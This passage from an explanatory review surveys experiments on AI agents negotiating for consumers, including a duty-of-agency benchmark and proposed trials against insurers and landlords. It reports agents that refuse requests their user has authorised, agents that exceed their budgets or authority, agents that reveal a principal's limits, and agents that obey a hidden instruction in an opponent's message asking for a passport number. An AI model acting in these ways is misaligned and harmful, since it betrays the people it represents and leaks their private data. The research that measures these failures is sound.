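The agents also sometimes misjudged what their own users wanted, a problem unrelated to their opponents. One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) described a follow-up in which employees at six offices traded books through Claude agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because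 they traded poorly. A patient's agent could similarly fight for full reimbursement of one drug when the patient would rather switch to another that the insurer already covers.

### Buyers and sellers with unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated retail negotiations in which the seller's agent knew the product's wholesale cost and the buyer's agent did not. The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. Nine models each played buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves, on 50 of the products with five different buyer budgets.

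The researchers compared the same purchases across different pairs of models to measure how much a weak agent costs a buyer. Buyers with a weak agent facing a seller's strong agent paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was as strong as the seller's. That would be $600 on a $30,000 car.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by as much as 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If that held generally, a company would gain more from a better agent than its customers would from theirs. But GPT-3.5 was the weakest model in the study, and in Anthropic's market the advantage of a better model was almost the same for buyers and sellers.

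Some agents also broke their instructions. Buying agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and selling agents sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost. Buying agents with large budgets settled too readily, despite instructions to get the lowest price, while those with small budgets got bigger discounts on the same products. This is partly because an agent that keeps to a small budget can only agree to low prices, but the difference still suggests that you may pay more if you tell an agent how much you can afford.

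All the models in the study are old. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, and even o3, the best negotiator, is far behind today's models, so the ranking doesn't show which agent someone should use in December 2026.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the study exactly, but several experiments from 2026 test parts of it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a simulated supply chain. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped roles as buyer and seller, the division of the gains shifted by roughly 17 percentage points, which supports the finding that unequal agents get unequal deals. However, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it negotiated against other companies' models. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller in those negotiations.

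*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models against an opponent that followed a fixed bargaining policy. Twelve captured more of the gains as sellers than as buyers, and none reached agreement more often as a seller. If this carries over to real shops, it would hurt consumers, who are usually the buyers.

A seller's private knowledge may help less than it did in the shop simulation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain when only one side had certain information. With all five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the better-informed side got the smaller share. Perhaps the informed agents were too honest about what they knew. A company could presumably train its own agent to be less forthcoming, so the customer's advantage may not last.

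Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market of many buyers and sellers and found that leading models did well under ideal conditions but worse at larger scale. Manipulation worked on some models, and some favoured whichever offer arrived first. A customer's agent that contacts fifty internet providers might therefore choose worse than one that contacts three.

### Five duties turned into checks

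Most of these experiments measure who got the better price. But a lawyer or estate agent can get a good price and still betray the client, for instance by passing on a medical secret. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, took five duties from the American law of agency and wrote computer checks for each. In the resulting test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the "principal" is the person the agent represents, as in law.

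| Duty | What the agent must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never agree to terms worse than the principal's limit | Accepting $90 when the limit was $100 |
| Obedience | Stay within its authority and ask before going beyond it | Accepting an offer it had to check first |
| Confidentiality | Keep secret the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts | Mentioning a diagnosis or a deadline |
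| Candour | Report offers accurately | Asking the principal to approve an offer nobody made |
| Diligence | Pursue the available remedies | Giving up when a company falsely claims there is no appeal |

The main score, faithful success, requires the agent to reach the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. The right outcome is usually a deal within the limit, but in a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

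The 252 situations include disputes with insurers, hospitals, landlords and refund desks, and sales between private individuals. Each appears seven times, with the other side using a different tactic each time, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. In one version the other side cooperates. In the others it makes very low offers, refuses to compromise, invents a deadline or a rule, asks for information it doesn't need, or hides an instruction to the agent in its message.

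The opponent is a script, not a language model. It starts with a low offer and has a secret maximum, which rises if the agent sends relevant evidence or escalates the complaint. Each time the agent rejects an offer or makes a counter-offer, the script raises its offer by a fixed fraction of the gap between its last offer and its maximum. Every model therefore faces the same opponent, so any difference in results must come from what the agent did.

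### How one sentence can cost $70

Suppose a customer paid $240 for a coffee machine that broke within a week. She tells her agent to get as much back as possible, to accept nothing below $100, and to ask her before accepting anything below $150. The shop's script opens at $60 and closes half the remaining gap to its maximum with each new offer. This example applies Liu's rules to invented numbers.

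| Turn | The agent's action | Shop's secret maximum | Shop's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $120 | $60 |
| 1 | Sends the receipt | $160 | $60 |
| 2 | Asks for $240 | $160 | $110 |
| 3 | Takes the complaint to a manager | $200 | $110 |
| 4 | Asks for $220 | $200 | $155 |
| 5 | Asks for $170 | $200 | Accepts $170 |

The test measures the customer's gain as a share of what a faithful agent could have won above her limit:

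gain = (refund − limit) ÷ (best possible refund − limit)

Here it is (170 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.70.

Now suppose that in turn 2 the agent adds, "My client can't accept less than $100." The script then offers exactly $100 and stays there. The gain is zero, and the customer gets $70 less than she would have otherwise. She may never find out, because when the agent asks whether to accept $100, she remembers that this was her limit and says yes. The record shows that she approved the deal, on terms she had said were acceptable.

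Liu ran the same comparison across the test with a simple program that shares evidence, escalates complaints and never reveals secrets. The program's average gain was 0.70. With one added sentence disclosing the limit, the average fell to 0.00, and the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 82% to 60%.

Real opponents may exploit a stated limit less than the script does. In the script, the other side believes the limit and exploits it fully, whereas people often treat "my final offer" as a bluff. Liu also notes that today's language models often fail to exploit an opponent's known limit. But a company could exploit it without a clever model, by giving its agent a rule to offer whatever minimum the customer mentions.

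### Deals that broke a duty

Across 17 models that anyone can download, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, while the simple program reached 92%. Even the best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had an average gain of only 0.32, less than half the program's. The program had some advantage because its author knew how the scenarios were built, but its results show that the tasks were possible.

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these breached at least one of the three main duties. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Models that reached more agreements also tended to have more faithful successes, so the number of agreements is a reasonable rough way to compare agents. But a customer cannot use it to determine whether the agent was faithful in her own case.

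Agents were more likely to reveal a limit to the other side than to accept terms below it. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios and accepted terms below it in 1% to 26%. In one billing dispute, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 and added that the customer would complain to the state if the credit was below $145. The provider then offered $145, and they settled for that amount.

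The most effective tactic was a hidden instruction. When the opponent's message contained a fake "compliance check" asking for a customer's passport number and address, one model supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the scenarios that included them. Invented deadlines and rules made almost no difference. When a company refused to change its position, agents took the complaint further only 56% of the time, although that option was always available.

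Liu tried three fixes on one model:

- A checklist of duties in the agent's instructions had no significant effect.
- Longer instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Faithful success fell too.
- A program that blocked unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them but did nothing about secrets, because it didn't read the agent's messages.

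A filter on outgoing messages might catch some of those secrets. A customer could also withhold her real limit and have the agent bring her each offer, since the agent can't reveal a number it was never given. But she would then have to decide on each offer herself, which is part of the work she wanted the agent to do.

The results are weak evidence about the best agents someone could use today, because Liu did not test the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or the largest downloadable ones. Most of the models that can reason at length before answering ran with that feature switched off. Stronger models might keep secrets much better. The results are more relevant to the free, independent agents that some supporters of consumer-advocate agents want, because those would probably run on downloadable models.

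### An agent that was too cautious

In Greenwood's tests, the agent showed a different weakness: it sometimes refused requests that the user had authorised. Greenwood gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a contract that listed its duties and a file of what the user had authorised. The model then responded to 47 invented situations, and a second language model judged whether it had acted as a loyal agent should. GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios.

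Conflicts of interest were only a small part of the headline result, which covers many duties. The check for whether payments from sellers influenced the agent applied to just two of the 40 consumer scenarios. The agent passed both, but an agent that favoured sellers who paid half the time would still have a one in four chance of passing both. Greenwood chose the scenarios by hand and has not measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs.

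GPT-4o-mini's refusals resemble what happened when Liu used the longer instructions. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing very little, but that doesn't help someone who needs a refund. A fair test has to count both the rules the agent breaks and the tasks it fails to complete.

### A go-between that owes duties to both sides

Some disputes may not need an agent on each side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI system that helps both parties improve a deal they have already made. In January 2026 they recruited 344 people online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a fictional web address. Half the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

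A buyer who needs the address by Friday has good reason to hide her deadline until the price is settled, because the seller could ask for more. After that, she can safely mention it, and the seller may be happy to hurry. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of second round in 1985, but earlier software left people to reopen the negotiation themselves, and few succeeded. In one study, 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement improved their deal.

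Of the 75 pairs with an AI go-between, 65 accepted the new proposal. Their average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among pairs without a go-between, and they also rated the deals as fairer. The go-between left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added details that people had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

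Participants gave these ratings straight after a short exercise with a few dollars at stake. The other pairs had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention or from hearing that the new deal was good for everyone. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge both problems and suggest testing whether people carry out the added terms and still value them later.

A go-between would suit a tenant and landlord who both want repairs done but can't agree on a date. It would do much less for a tenant whose landlord is wrongly keeping a $1,000 deposit, because one side can gain only what the other loses. The two sides also still have reason to keep secrets if they will deal with each other again. A tenant who admits that she can't afford to move may get worse terms at the next renewal if the landlord finds out.

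The usual objection to such dual loyalties is that a company's duty to its shareholders gets in the way. Yang and Nyarko say this objection has less force when the go-between serves two individuals once and doesn't profit from their information. It would regain some force if a landlord with two thousand apartments paid for the service and could replace the supplier.

### What the experiments agree on

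The designs differ so much that agreement between them is informative.

| Experiment | The other side | What the researchers measured | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal (Anthropic) | Colleagues' agents | Real prices and survey answers | Friendly volunteers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Another model | Prices and broken budgets | Old models |
| Liu | A script | Gains and breaches of duty | No leading closed models |
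| Greenwood | Varies by scenario | A model's judgement of loyalty | One small model, 47 cases |
| Yang and Nyarko | A real person | Acceptance and satisfaction | No objective payoff |

The choice of model affects what people get in trades of both old bikes and simulated cars. But bigger models aren't always better agents. For example, Qwen did poorly as a seller, and Liu found no statistically significant trend with size within the two model families where size could be compared.

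The experiments also show that a completed deal doesn't prove the agent was loyal to its user. Buyers' agents completed purchases that went over budget, and nearly half of the agreements in Liu's test breached a duty. Users' satisfaction is not a safe substitute for checking the deals, since Anthropic's volunteers rated the two models' deals almost equally fair.

The experiments' results differ on how much instructions matter. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices. In the book-trading experiment, the model likewise mattered more than its instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, the strongest influence on who got what was how patient the researchers told an agent to be, which accounted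 for 90% of the differences their analysis could explain.

Both results could be right. Telling an agent to be aggressive mostly changes how it talks, while telling it to be patient changes how long it holds out for a better offer. The 90% also depends on how widely the researchers varied patience compared with everything else. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed. If that is right, agents could produce unequal results even when everyone has the same model, because some people know better than others what to ask for.

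### What a trial against a real company would need

Researchers could recruit patients whose health insurer has refused to cover a treatment. They would randomly offer some an agent that uses a leading model and others an agent that uses a cheaper one, and give the rest only the usual advice leaflet. A second trial could do the same for tenants facing a rent increase. The researchers would need to measure more than how many people reached a deal.

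| Question | Against an insurer | Against a landlord |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person get? | Treatment received and bills paid | Rent and fees paid over the next year |
| Was the person entitled to it? | Doctors and lawyers review the file without knowing who had an agent | Housing lawyers review the lease in the same way |
| Was the agent loyal? | Medical details it shared unnecessarily | Spending limits or moving dates it revealed |
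| What did it cost the person? | Hours spent, fees and delays in care | Hours spent, fees and damage to the tenancy |
| Did anyone else pay? | Approval rates for other patients | Rents of tenants without agents |

The second row separates good advocacy from mere persistence. If an agent wins treatments that patients were not due, its success rate goes up even though it has not corrected a mistake.

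The last row affects how researchers assign the agents. If a landlord recovers discounts by raising other tenants' rents, those tenants' losses will make the agents seem more beneficial than they are. Researchers could avoid much of this bias by offering agents in some buildings and none in others, then comparing average rents across whole buildings. They would need more tenants, because rents within one building tend to move together.

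If 34% of appeals normally succeed, as in US marketplace insurance, a trial would need about 145 patients per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 1,000 per group. If only half of the patients offered the agent used it, the trial would need roughly four times as many patients. Such low use is a serious risk, given how little some tenants gained from an online self-help tool in Arizona.

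The researchers might also compare an agent that acts alone with one that only advises. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment with more than 200 people in which participants preferred an adviser that left them in control, but got better results when an AI system negotiated for them. A patient might accept a worse chance of success to be able to read every message before it goes to the insurer.

A short trial could miss the company's response. An insurer may approve a few hundred well-written appeals, but a hundred thousand would give it a reason to buy its own agent or demand more paperwork. The researchers would need to continue the trial after the company noticed, and record when it changed its software or procedures.

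Some companies would refuse to deal with the agents. Their terms of service may forbid automated access, and Pattison and colleagues report that platforms often secretly block or slow agents. The researchers would have to record every blocked attempt and keep the people whose agents were blocked in the results. Otherwise, the results would show only how well agents do against companies willing to deal with them.
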